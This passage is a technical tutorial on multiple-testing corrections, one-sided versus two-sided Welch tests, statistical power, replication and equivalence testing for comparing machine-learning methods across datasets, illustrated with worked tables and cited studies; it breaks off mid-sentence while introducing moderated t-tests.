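*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a new reinforcement-learning method with three baselines in ten environments, using two-sided Welch tests on ten runs per method. It applies Holm's correction separately to the ten tests for each baseline. The new method was significantly better in 28 of the 30 comparisons. The chance of at least one false positive is at most 5% for each baseline, but it could be as high as 15% across all three. This hardly matters with 28 significant results, though it would if there were only two.

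When each dataset has several tests, it often helps to combine them into one p-value per dataset before correcting. The right combination depends on the claim:

- For "B beats all three baselines on this dataset", use the largest of the three p-values. The claim is false if any one of the three comparisons is, so this needs no further correction within the dataset.
- For "B is better on at least one of these three metrics", use three times the smallest p-value, capped at 1.

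The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then takes the ten combined p-values.

### Dependence between tests

The proof above assumed that each true null's p-value is independent of the others. If the researcher trains both methods separately on every dataset, the run-to-run errors are independent and so are the tests. Two common designs make the tests dependent.

Reusing baseline runs makes the tests dependent. Suppose three new methods are compared with the same five runs of A on one dataset. If those runs happened to score low, all three methods look better than they are. With equal variances and equal numbers of runs, the differences from A have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

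The other is to score the same trained models on several test sets. A lucky training run may then do well on all of them, especially if the test sets overlap or come from the same source. A run may also do better on programming questions at the expense of prose, which makes the correlation negative.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the FDR stays at or below q × m₀/m under a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset, or PRDS. Write X for the list of test statistics, and call a set of outcomes increasing if raising any of the statistics never takes the list out of it. An example is the set where datasets 2 and 3 both have t above 2. PRDS requires that for every increasing set D and every true null i,

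P(X is in D, given that X_i = x) never decreases as x increases.

In plain terms, a high statistic on a dataset where B is no better must never make high statistics on other datasets less likely. One-sided tests with jointly normal statistics meet this condition if no true null's statistic is negatively correlated with any other statistic. Statistics from datasets where B is better may be correlated with each other in any way.

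PRDS is a stronger condition than the procedure requires. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) calls PRDS quite restrictive and gives a weaker sufficient condition, which involves a single expected value instead of every increasing set.

When the tests are positively dependent, the procedure still controls the average share of wins that are false, but that share varies more from study to study. In the extreme case of ten identical tests and no real improvement, 95% of studies would have no wins and 5% would have ten false ones.

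Negative dependence often arises when methods build on each other. If C is B plus one more component, a researcher may test whether B beats A and whether C beats B. When B's runs are unusually good by chance, B looks better against A and C looks worse against B, so the two differences have a correlation of about −0.5. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) cites older examples in which the FDR exceeds q because one-sided tests are negatively correlated. For two normal tests with q = 0.05, the excess is less than 0.1 percentage points.

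Benjamini and Yekutieli also give a correction that works under any dependence. It runs the same procedure with q divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For ten tests this sum is 2.93, so q = 0.05 becomes 0.017. For 100 tests the sum is 5.19. In the worked example, the thresholds at ranks 1 to 5 fall to 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051, 0.0068 and 0.0085, and only two of the five wins remain.

The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction can be more conservative than Bonferroni, as *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) points out. If one of ten p-values were 0.004 and the other nine were large, the 0.004 would count as a win under Bonferroni but not under Benjamini-Yekutieli. Holm's procedure also works under any dependence between the p-values and gives a stronger guarantee, so it's the better choice when it finds as many wins.

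The sum also limits the FDR of the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when the tests are dependent. With ten datasets and q = 0.05, the FDR is at most 0.05 × 2.93 = 14.6% under any form of dependence. When every null hypothesis is true, there is a distribution that reaches such a bound, but Benjamini and Yekutieli describe it as bizarre and rare in practice.

*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) showed that the procedure does not always control the FDR for correlated two-sided normal tests, disproving a long-standing conjecture. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, then proved an upper bound on the FDR for normal tests with known variances, which holds for any correlations and any number of tests. At q = 0.05 the bound for one-sided tests is about 63%, so it improves on the harmonic-sum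 bound only above roughly 100,000 tests.

Wei gives a numerical example with 199 true nulls that have correlations of 0.09 with each other and −0.3 with one real effect. For one-sided tests, the FDR was 0.988 times q at q = 0.05 and 1.011 times q at q = 0.005, so it exceeded q at the stricter level by about 1% of q. One example can't rule out larger failures, but mild correlations of this kind seem a minor concern compared with inaccurate p-values.

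### What the proofs cover for t statistics

For independent t-tests, the proof that the procedure controls the false discovery rate needs only valid p-values, meaning that a true null has at most a 1% chance of producing a p-value below 0.01, and likewise for every other threshold. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that comparisons in separate subgroups are independent if they don't pool information across subgroups. Welch tests with separate runs on each dataset meet this condition because each test estimates its variances from its own runs.

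The remaining weakness is that Welch's p-values are only approximately valid. If every true null had three times the intended false positive rate at each threshold the procedure uses, the FDR would be three times q × m₀/m. Those thresholds run from 0.005 to 0.05 with ten datasets, and start at 0.0005 with 100. The last section gave examples with skewed or all-or-nothing scores in which the false positive rate was much more than three times the intended rate, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix that.

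For dependent t tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli have a proof for one-sided tests under three conditions:

- The mean differences are jointly normal, and each true null's difference has no negative correlation with any other.
- Every test divides by the same estimate of the standard deviation, which is independent of the mean differences.
- The level q is below 1/2.

Such t statistics don't satisfy PRDS, because a small estimate of the standard deviation pushes positive values of t up and negative values down. But when q is below 1/2, a one-sided test rejects only when t is positive, and the proof needs PRDS only for positive t. *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing* (2023) explains that the usual ways of checking PRDS fail for two-sided normal and t tests.

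This result covers several new methods tested against one baseline with a pooled variance. It doesn't cover Welch tests that share baseline runs, because each Welch test has its own standard error. The shared runs still shift the comparisons in the same direction, so the FDR probably stays close to its bound, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction and Holm's procedure cover that design if the p-values are valid.

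### Welch tests under both corrections

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, compared the two FDR corrections in an experiment where they knew which null hypotheses were true. They studied simulated robots whose observations included irrelevant measurements, and tried to identify which measurements the robots' actions affected. They recorded 80 trajectories with ordinary actions and 80 with random ones, and used Welch tests to compare each measurement between the two groups over three time intervals. They multiplied the smallest of the three p-values by three, as in the rule for "at least one" above, then corrected across the 56 to 74 measurements in each task rather than across datasets.

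They also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of means. The table gives averages over 60 results per combination, at q = 0.05. Recall is the share of real effects found.

| Test | Correction | False share | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welch | Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.087 | 0.975 |
| Welch | Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.000 | 0.954 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.054 | 0.969 |
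| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.007 | 0.938 |

The false share for Welch with Benjamini-Hochberg was well above 5%. Independent tests with valid p-values would have given at most about 4%, because only about three-quarters of the measurements were irrelevant. Liu and colleagues attribute the excess to dependence between the measurements, some of which they had designed to resemble real ones.

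Dependence may explain only part of the excess. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests used the same trajectories, with the same dependence between measurements, and their false share was only 5.4%. Some of the excess could therefore come from Welch p-values that were too small. The 60 results, which come from three tasks, five seeds and four versions of the environment, also overlap. Average accuracy was identical in pairs of those versions, so there may be only about 30 distinct results.

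The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction removed the false findings whatever their cause, because for this many tests it amounts to running Benjamini-Hochberg at about 0.01 instead of 0.05. Recall fell by only 2.1 percentage points because 80 trajectories per group gave strong evidence for most real effects. With five runs per method, the evidence is usually much weaker, and the same correction can remove most of the findings. In the worked example, it removed three of the five wins.

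## When a one-sided test is justified

In the last section's worked example, one-sided tests gave five wins and two-sided tests only two, so the choice of test needs a good reason.

The one-sided null hypothesis is that B's true mean is at most A's, so rejecting it supports only the claim that B's mean is higher. If the test doesn't reject it, the methods may be equal, B may be worse, or B may be better by too little to detect. A two-sided test's null hypothesis is that the means are equal. Its p-value is twice the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, so when B scores higher, as predicted, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one.

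Researchers who reject the two-sided null hypothesis usually then say which method is better. Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) points out that a two-sided test at 0.05 then works as two directional tests, each with a 2.5% error rate. Switching to a one-sided test at 0.05 doubles the rate of false wins for B, from 2.5% to 5%, and prevents researchers from reporting a loss.

### The dispute over one-sided tests

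Lakens (2016) argues for one-sided tests whenever the hypothesis has a direction. His example is a lecturer deciding whether weekly quizzes improve exam grades. The lecturer will drop the quizzes if they don't help, whether they are useless or harmful. For 80% power, a one-sided test needs only about 79% of the sample that a two-sided test needs. With five runs per method and a true standardised difference of 1, a one-sided test has a power of 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a two-sided test.

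A reader points out the drawback in a comment under the post. If quizzes do nothing, the lecturer adopts them 5% of the time after a one-sided test but only 2.5% of the time after a two-sided one. If researchers generally switched to one-sided tests at 0.05, they would therefore adopt more useless methods. Someone who wants to test in one direction without loosening the standard can run a one-sided test at 0.025.

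The second objection is that researchers can't report harm as a finding when they use a one-sided test. Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, say that researchers who use one should explain both why they care more about one direction and why they would treat a large difference in the other direction just like a small, non-significant one in the expected direction. Lakens replies that researchers can still describe a surprising loss, but they need new data to test it.

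Machine-learning comparisons usually meet the first condition, because B is designed to outperform A. Whether they meet the second depends on how the result will be used. A company that will keep A unless B is better can treat a loss and a tie alike, but a paper that recommends B to people with many kinds of data must distinguish them, because those readers need to know where B performs worse than A.

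The third objection is that researchers can choose the direction after seeing the scores. If they always test in whichever direction the data favor, a threshold of 0.05 gives a 10% false positive rate. When researchers compare a new method with a baseline, they are more likely to be tempted to switch tests. Suppose a researcher runs a two-sided test, then switches to a one-sided test if B is ahead but not significantly so. With equal means, this produces a false win 5% of the time and a false loss 2.5%, or 7.5% in total. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST* notes that readers are most suspicious when a result is significant only in the one-sided test.

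Writing down the direction and the test in advance removes this problem. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, defends one-sided tests only when researchers have clearly preregistered them. Sometimes a one-sided test leads to the same conclusion as a two-sided one. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, used one-sided t-tests to compare programs from five evolutionary searches with standard baselines. All the p-values in the main comparison were below 0.001, so doubling them to get two-sided values would still leave them below 0.002.

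### The ten datasets with two-sided p-values

The table converts the worked example. The ranks and Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds are for the two-sided p-values, with q = 0.05.

| One-sided p | Higher mean | Two-sided p | Rank | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0004 | B | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.003 | B | 0.006 | 2 | 0.010 |
| 0.0155 | B | 0.031 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 0.016 | B | 0.032 | 4 | 0.020 |
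| 0.024 | B | 0.048 | 5 | 0.025 |
| 0.041 | B | 0.082 | 7 | 0.035 |
| 0.12 | B | 0.24 | 8 | 0.040 |
| 0.38 | B | 0.76 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 0.71 | A | 0.58 | 9 | 0.045 |
| 0.96 | A | 0.08 | 6 | 0.030 |

Five two-sided p-values are still below 0.05, but only the first two are below their Benjamini-Hochberg thresholds, so the other three wins depended on the one-sided test.

B did worse on the last dataset. A one-sided test for harm gives p = 0.04 there, slightly stronger evidence than the p = 0.041 in B's favour four rows higher. Neither result is significant after correction, but a list of one-sided tests for improvement would show the last dataset only as "no improvement".

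### Testing both directions in one family

One remedy is to test for both improvement and harm on every dataset and correct all 20 p-values together. This gives the same findings as the two-sided analysis. The smaller p-value in each pair is half the two-sided p-value, but correcting for 20 tests instead of 10 also halves each threshold. The larger p-value is always at least 0.5, so it never passes.

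The error to control is then a claim in the wrong direction, or a claim of any difference when there is none. For independent tests, the argument from the last section gives a limit on the expected share of such errors:

- A dataset on which the means are exactly equal contributes at most q/m, because a claim in either direction would be false.
- A dataset with a real difference contributes at most q/(2m), because only one direction is false.

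If no two means are exactly equal, the expected share of wrong claims is therefore at most q/2, or 2.5% here. *Asymptotic false discovery control of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for pairwise comparisons* (2017) obtains similar limits for large sets of dependent comparisons among several means.

Two different training methods seldom have exactly the same mean. A researcher who accepts this can run the two-sided analysis at q = 0.10 and still limit wrong claims to 5% on average. In the example, this restores all five wins. The two-sided analysis always keeps every win from the one-sided analysis at 0.05, because the p-values and thresholds both double, and it can also report losses. However, if all the means were equal, the chance of at least one false claim would be 10% instead of 5%.

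The limit applies to wins and losses together, and *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), a study of corrections for brain images, warns that it doesn't hold for each direction separately. If B is better on 30 datasets and never worse, the 30 wins loosen the thresholds, and any reported loss is false. Correcting each direction separately controls the false discovery rate among wins and among losses. In the example, separate corrections at 0.05 give five wins and no losses. Keeping the overall error rate at 5% when no differences exist requires halving the level in each direction, which reduces the wins to two again.

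In a follow-up post, Lakens (2016) suggests a compromise for single tests, splitting the 0.05 into 0.04 for the expected direction and 0.01 for the other. *Simultaneous directional inference* (Heller, 2023) gives a method that chooses each effect's direction from the data, adjusts the p-value for that choice, and gives lower bounds on how many effects are positive and how many are negative. The probability of making any wrong inference is at most 5%.

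### Reporting every signed difference

A simpler remedy is to report B minus A for every dataset, with its sign and an interval, whichever test is used to determine wins. On dataset 10 of the running example, the one-sided p-value was 0.846, which is not very informative. The difference was −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to 1.4, so B might be almost four points worse there.

This does not reduce power, because it adds no tests. It also does not protect against false alarms, so a reader who picks out the worst of many differences should expect part of that loss to be due to chance. A 95% interval may include zero even when a one-sided test at 0.05 is significant, as on dataset 5, because such a test corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval.

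### When B is worse on many datasets

If B is truly worse on a dataset, its one-sided p-value tends to be close to 1. Statisticians call such p-values conservative, because small values occur less often than the test allows for. Such p-values don't break control of the false discovery rate, but they can substantially reduce power (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025, *Multiple Testing of One-Sided Hypotheses with Conservative p-values*).

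Suppose the worked example had 30 more datasets, all with p-values near 1. These datasets would almost never produce a false win, but they would raise m from 10 to 40 and cut every threshold to a quarter of its value. Only one of the five wins would remain. If the methods were equal on five of the 40 datasets and B was much worse on 30, the actual false discovery rate would be about 0.05 × 5/40, or 0.6%, which is about an eighth of the 5% the researcher intended.

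Dropping the large p-values after seeing them would make the remaining analysis invalid. Zhao, Small and Su (2017), in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative*, propose a valid alternative in which the researcher fixes a cutoff such as 0.5 in advance, keeps only the p-values below it, divides them by the cutoff, and corrects the results as usual. The division accounts for the selection because, if the means are equal, a p-value below 0.5 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so doubling it gives an ordinary p-value. Zhao and colleagues prove that the method also works for conservative p-values from many standard one-sided tests, provided the tests are independent, but their proof does not cover Welch's p-values, which are approximate.

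With the 30 extra datasets, this method finds two wins instead of one, but on the original ten it finds two instead of five. With a cutoff of 0.5, it makes the thresholds more lenient only when B has the lower average on more than half of the datasets. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues with 1,000 tests and a Bonferroni correction, the method raised the average number of real effects found from 10.8 to 12.8 when the other effects were negative. When the other effects were zero, it missed almost no additional real effects, but only 20 of the 1,000 effects were real. It would miss more in a comparison where B is better on half of the datasets.

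The method suits a search for harm when B is mostly better. In the ten-dataset example, the smallest p-value for harm is 0.04, which Bonferroni multiplies by ten to get 0.40. Only two of the p-values for harm are below 0.5, so the conditional version gives 2 × 0.04/0.5 = 0.16. That is still weak evidence, but the correction weakens it less. Zhao and colleagues had this kind of question in mind, such as whether a school calendar that helps on average harms some schools.

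Seo and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of the test statistics under the null hypothesis and recompute the p-values from it. In a comparison of 5,746 protein measurements between two types of ovarian tumour, their method made 400 discoveries, against 318 with the cutoff method and 260 with neither. Ten datasets are far too few to estimate that distribution.

### A study of private training

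In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) asked whether differentially private training reduces performance and widens the gaps between groups, such as men and women. This kind of training limits each example's influence and adds noise so that the model reveals little about any individual. They compared it with ordinary training using one-sided Welch tests in both directions, without a correction.

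Five-fold cross-validation gave five models per procedure, so the scores weren't fully independent. Demelius and colleagues counted a difference as significant if the one-sided p-value in the direction of the observed difference was below 0.05. When the true means are equal, this rule has a false positive rate of 10%, the same as a two-sided test at 0.10. *Sidenote on sidedness*, from the makers of the brain-imaging program AFNI, warns that running both one-sided tests without correction always inflates the error rate in this way.

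The effect depends on how they present the results. Their main table marks only the comparisons in which private training did worse, so each has a 5% chance of a false mark if the means are equal. The full 10% applies to their heatmaps, which classify private training as better, similar or worse for each combination of hyperparameters. The heatmaps cover 534 combinations across six datasets. With two measures for each, that makes 1,068 comparisons. If privacy had no effect, about 107 of these would show a difference, half in favour of private training. The rare settings in which private training did better may therefore be due to chance.

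Demelius and colleagues say they did not correct for multiple comparisons because an overly conservative adjustment might hide meaningful effects. That is a fair concern about Bonferroni, which would require a p-value of 0.0006 for the 83 comparisons in the main table. But the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have kept all 47 comparisons that the table marks as significantly worse. Welch's test on the published means and standard deviations gives them p-values of at most about 0.026, below the procedure's threshold of 0.028 at rank 47 of 83. Applying the procedure to only the 65 fairness comparisons would have removed between one and three of their 29 significance marks.

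Marking only one direction also hides significant differences in the other. By the same test, private training significantly narrowed the gap between groups in nine of the 36 unmarked fairness comparisons. One is on Compas, a dataset for predicting re-arrest, where the larger of the two error-rate gaps between men and women fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Private training also lowered accuracy from 65% to 55%, while always predicting "no re-arrest" would be right about 52% of the time. The gap probably narrowed because the private models gave nearly everyone the same answer, but the table leaves this result unmarked, just as it would if there were no difference.

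## How many runs are needed, and what a non-significant result means

When a dataset has no significance mark in a results table, B may be no better there, or the experiment may have had too few runs to detect the improvement. The second explanation is often more likely, because the test has little power with only a few runs per method, and correcting for many datasets lowers it further.

### Power before and after correction

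Suppose both methods have n runs and the same true standard deviation, and let d be the true difference in means divided by that standard deviation. The t statistic then tends to fall near d√(n/2). For n = 5 and d = 1, that value is 1.58, but a one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires at least 1.86. Welch's test detects the improvement about 40% of the time, slightly less often than Student's.

With ten datasets and q = 0.05, a dataset that is the only one significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction must have a p-value of at most 0.005. This stricter threshold raises the critical value of t to 3.36 and reduces power from 40% to about 8%.

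The table gives the smallest observed gap that passes, in run-to-run standard deviations, when the two sample variances are equal. Unequal sample variances raise these figures.

| Runs per method | One dataset alone (0.005) | Five datasets together (0.025) | All ten together (0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

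If the true gap is exactly this size, the result will be significant only about half the time, because the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it.

The last two columns are lower because the procedure's threshold rises with the number of small p-values. If five of the ten datasets have p-values of 0.025 or less, all five pass, even though each might have failed if it were the only one with a small p-value. Suppose each method has five runs and B's true advantage on one dataset is two standard deviations. If the methods are equal on the other nine datasets, B wins on that dataset in about 43% of studies. If B has the same advantage on all ten, it wins on that dataset in about 86% of studies. The procedure is therefore better at detecting a method that helps on many datasets than one that helps on a single dataset.

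### Choosing the number of runs

For a one-sided test at threshold α with 80% power, a good first estimate of the number of runs per method is

n ≈ 2(z + 0.84)²/d²,

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. This gives 12.4/d² at a threshold of 0.05 and 23.4/d² at 0.005, so a dataset that has to pass alone needs nearly twice as many runs. The exact numbers are slightly higher because the variances are estimates. The table compares them with the recommendations of Colas and colleagues, which are for two-sided tests at 0.05.

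| True standardised difference | One-sided, 0.05 | One-sided, 0.005 | Colas and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51 | 96 | about 100 |
| 1 | 14 | 26 | about 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 to 10 |

Their figures are rounded to the sample sizes they simulated. For two-sided tests on normal scores, 64, 17 and 6 runs are enough.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) suggests at least 10 runs and calls 30 comfortable. At a significance threshold of 0.005, 10 runs give 80% power to detect a difference of about 1.7 standard deviations, while 30 runs give the same power for a difference of about 0.9.

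Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show what extra runs can do in *How Many Random Seeds?*, which compares two variants of a reinforcement-learning method on a simulated running task. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.1. They estimated that a one-sided test would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. With ten seeds, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and they report a p-value of 0.0037. The published means and standard deviations give a larger p-value, about 0.011, which is still significant.

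Comparisons with five seeds can also produce false positives. In the same paper, comparing two sets of five runs of one program gave a p-value of 0.031.

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained image models on computer-generated scenes chosen to be difficult, then searched for the scene on which each model made its largest error. On one task, estimating the orientation of surfaces, their method had a lower average error than all four baselines with five seeds each, but three of the four comparisons were not significant. One of their method's five runs had an error of 44 degrees, while the other four had errors of 19 to 28 degrees.

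They then estimated the power of their test, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test, by resampling the observed scores. If a baseline's error were 1.5 times their method's, the test would detect the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures are rough because they rest on five scores per method. A separate replication with fifteen seeds gave p-values of at most 0.002 against every baseline. The strongest ordinary baseline's error was 1.62 times their method's in the replication and 1.63 times in the original, so the extra seeds strengthened the evidence but barely changed the estimate.

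### Pilots that are too small

To plan a study this way, a researcher needs the standard deviation, which usually comes from a small pilot. With five pilot runs per method, the number of runs needed could plausibly be from half to 3.7 times the calculated number, according to Knopov and Shvai. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a researcher chooses 7 runs when 17 are needed, because the pilot underestimates both standard deviations by 40%. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many researchers can do for the whole experiment.

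A remedy that takes less computation is to plan with a pessimistic estimate of the variance. Knopov and Shvai tried this with equivalence tests on their 1,000 training runs of a small image classifier. They aimed for 80% power but achieved only 60% to 66% when they planned from the variance in a five-run pilot. Using an upper 80% confidence bound on the variance instead raised power to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. For five runs per method, this bound is 1.74 times the pilot's pooled variance.

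### Why significant gains are often exaggerated

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With five runs per method, the observed standardised difference on a dataset must be at least 2.1 to be significant at the 0.005 level. If the true standardised difference is 1, every significant result overstates it by a factor of two or more.

Part of this comes from samples that happen to have a small standard deviation, but the gap in points is inflated too. In this example, the average significant gap is about 1.9 times the true one at a threshold of 0.005 and about 1.5 times at 0.05. With 20 runs and a threshold of 0.05, it is only about 5% larger than the true gap.

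A researcher who plans a follow-up using a gap 1.9 times too large will choose fewer than a third of the runs the follow-up needs. The same bias affects a paper that reports B's average gain on only the datasets where B won significantly. The average over all ten datasets doesn't have this bias, because nobody selected those datasets by their results.

### How often a significant result replicates

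In *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, Berrar (2024) estimated how often a repeat of the same experiment with new data would again be significant in the same direction. For p-values just below 0.05, this happens about half the time. If the true effect equals the observed one, a new estimate is about equally likely to land on either side of the threshold.

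His simulations agree with this. In one, he compared two classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation 1,000 times, using a t-test corrected for overlapping training sets. When the average t statistic corresponded to a p-value of 0.05, 449 of the 1,000 comparisons were significant. When it corresponded to 0.0025, about 96% were. He concludes that a result needs a p-value near 0.003 to have about a 95% chance of replicating.

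That figure depends on the design. For a one-sided Welch test at 0.05, the same reasoning also gives about 0.003 with five runs per method, but about 0.0005 with many runs per method. In the running example, three wins remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The one with the largest p-value, on dataset 4, has a p-value of 0.013 against a threshold of 0.015. Even if the true gain equaled the observed gain, a repeat would have only about a 50% chance of passing that threshold again.

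These estimates assume that the observed effect is the true one, which is optimistic when a result was noticed because it was significant. In another of Berrar's simulations, repeated 1,000 times, one classifier beat the other on about 15 of 20 datasets on average, and a test that counts wins was significant in 54% of the repeats. In 90 repeats, the better classifier won on 18 datasets, which gives a p-value of 0.0004. A researcher who saw only one of those 90 would greatly overestimate the chance of replication.

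A single experiment gives only a vague idea of whether its result will replicate. For a cross-validation result with p = 0.05, Berrar's 95% interval for the replication probability runs from 5% to almost 100%. Non-significant results are just as unstable. When the average t statistic corresponded to a p-value of 0.085, 20% of the repeats were significant.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

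Training more models and testing again after a non-significant result, such as a p-value of 0.08, improves the estimate but raises the false positive rate. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and a researcher tests after five runs of each, then adds five more of each and retests only if the first p-value is above 0.05. The overall false positive rate is about 8% instead of 5%. A researcher who keeps adding runs and retesting with no upper limit will eventually find a significant advantage for B, even if the methods are identical.

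The p-value calculation assumes that the number of runs doesn't depend on the scores. Berrar's definition of a p-value explicitly includes the experimenter's stopping intentions. Adding runs only on datasets where the result narrowly missed significance is a particularly easy way to create false wins.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs beforehand. A researcher who wants to be able to stop early can plan two tests, one after five runs and one after ten, and use a significance threshold of 0.025 for each, which keeps the total false positive rate below 5%. It's also legitimate to run a new experiment and report it separately from the first, as Nugent and Deng did.

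Knopov and Shvai advise using pilot runs only for planning and leaving them out of the final test, because otherwise the number of runs depends on some of the scores being tested.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

Krishnamachari points out that a non-significant p-value is consistent both with equal methods and with too little power. The p-value alone can't separate the two, but a confidence interval for the difference often can. For Welch's test, the interval is

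(B's mean − A's mean) ± t* × standard error,

where t* is the critical value for Welch's degrees of freedom. For a 90% interval, t* is the value that the t distribution exceeds with probability 0.05.

The table gives 90% intervals for the five datasets of the running example whose uncorrected p-values were above 0.05.

| Dataset | B minus A | One-sided p | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
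| 6 | +1.7 | 0.134 | −1.0 to 4.4 |
| 7 | +0.4 | 0.307 | −1.0 to 1.8 |
| 8 | +0.1 | 0.391 | −0.6 to 0.8 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.664 | −2.6 to 1.6 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 0.846 | −3.3 to 0.9 |

The experiment rules out any difference of a full point in either direction on dataset 8, but B might be more than four points better on dataset 6. A table that calls both results ties would leave out this distinction.

The interval should be for the difference between the methods. Many papers instead draw a separate error bar for each method, and readers take overlapping bars as a sign that the methods are equal. On dataset 1, the separate 95% intervals overlap (69.0 to 73.0 for A and 71.1 to 78.9 for B), but the 95% interval for the difference is 0.1 to 7.9, which excludes zero.

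Confidence intervals reported only for the significant datasets miss the true gain too often, because a dataset is more likely to be significant when its gain is overestimated. If the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects R of m datasets at level q, raising the confidence level of the two-sided intervals to 1 − Rq/m corrects for this when the datasets are independent. With three of ten datasets significant and q = 0.05, the researcher would report 98.5% intervals.

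### Testing for equivalence

To claim that two methods perform equally well, a researcher first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other. Two one-sided Welch tests then check the two ends of the range, with

t₁ = (difference + δ)/standard error and t₂ = (δ − difference)/standard error.

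A large t₁ is evidence that B is not worse by δ or more, and a large t₂ is evidence that it is not better by δ or more. The methods count as equivalent at the 5% level if both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, so the larger one serves as the overall p-value. The two tests need no correction, because a false claim of equivalence requires both to reject. Checking whether the 90% interval lies between −δ and δ always gives the same result.

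With a margin of one point, dataset 8 passes. Its standard error is 0.35, so t₁ = 1.1/0.35 = 3.1 and t₂ = 0.9/0.35 = 2.6, and the larger p-value is 0.017. The other four datasets in the table fail. Krishnamachari uses a 95% interval for the same purpose, which is stricter and limits the error rate to 2.5%.

If B takes much less compute than A, it may be enough to show that B is not worse by δ or more. This is called non-inferiority, and it requires only the first of the two tests.

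A difference can be both significant and too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates for fine-tuning the 25 BERT models on the sentiment task. Accuracy differed by 0.84 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The difference was clearly real, but the two settings were equivalent within a margin of two points. The equivalence test was inconclusive for a margin of one point. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the researcher has to justify and set it before seeing the scores.

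A researcher who lists the datasets on which A and B are equivalent should correct the equivalence p-values for the number of datasets, just as for a list of wins. A single claim that A and B are equivalent on all ten datasets needs no correction, but the equivalence test must be significant on every one.

### How many runs equivalence takes

Knopov and Shvai derive a formula for the number of runs. The test declares equivalence when the observed difference is closer to zero than δ − 1.645 × standard error. If the true difference is zero and the standard error is known, the probability of this is

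2Φ(δ/standard error − 1.645) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this to 0.8 requires δ to be 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.93 standard errors. For two methods with n runs each and the same run-to-run standard deviation s, the standard error is s√(2/n), so

n ≥ 2s² × 2.93²/δ² ≈ 17.1 × (s/δ)².

Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of runs.

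They applied this to Knopov's earlier study of two ways to train an image model. Each method had two runs, scored by average AUROC for telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The means differed by 0.0056, which is within the chosen margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the allowed range of −0.01 to 0.01.

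With two runs per method and the observed standard deviation of 0.008, the experiment established equivalence in only about 3% of simulations. The formula gives 11 runs per method for 80% power, or 12 after allowing for the variance being estimated. A margin of 0.005 would require 45 runs per method.

Twelve runs are enough only if the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference is 0.0056, twelve runs give 36% power, and about 42 are needed for 80%. The standard deviation is also very uncertain because it comes from two runs per method, so Knopov and Shvai treat twelve as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

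Other data lead to the same conclusion about small samples. In a comparison of two optimisers (rules for updating a network's weights) on a small image classifier, ten pairs of runs were enough to certify equivalence within one percentage point. Only 7% of the possible sets of five pairs drawn from those ten were enough. On the language task where accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, certifying equivalence within one point would take 636 runs per method.

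An equivalence test can also pass when the true means differ by more than the margin. This may happen if B occasionally fails badly, because five runs will often include no failure.

### Borrowing variance information across datasets

With two or three runs, much of the power loss comes from not knowing the standard deviation. A moderated t-test improves each dataset's variance estimate by also using the other datasets. Statisticians developed it for gene-expression studies, which test thousands of genes with a few samples each, and the R package limma implements it.

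Let s² be a dataset's own pooled variance, with ν = 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. The test replaces it with a weighted average,

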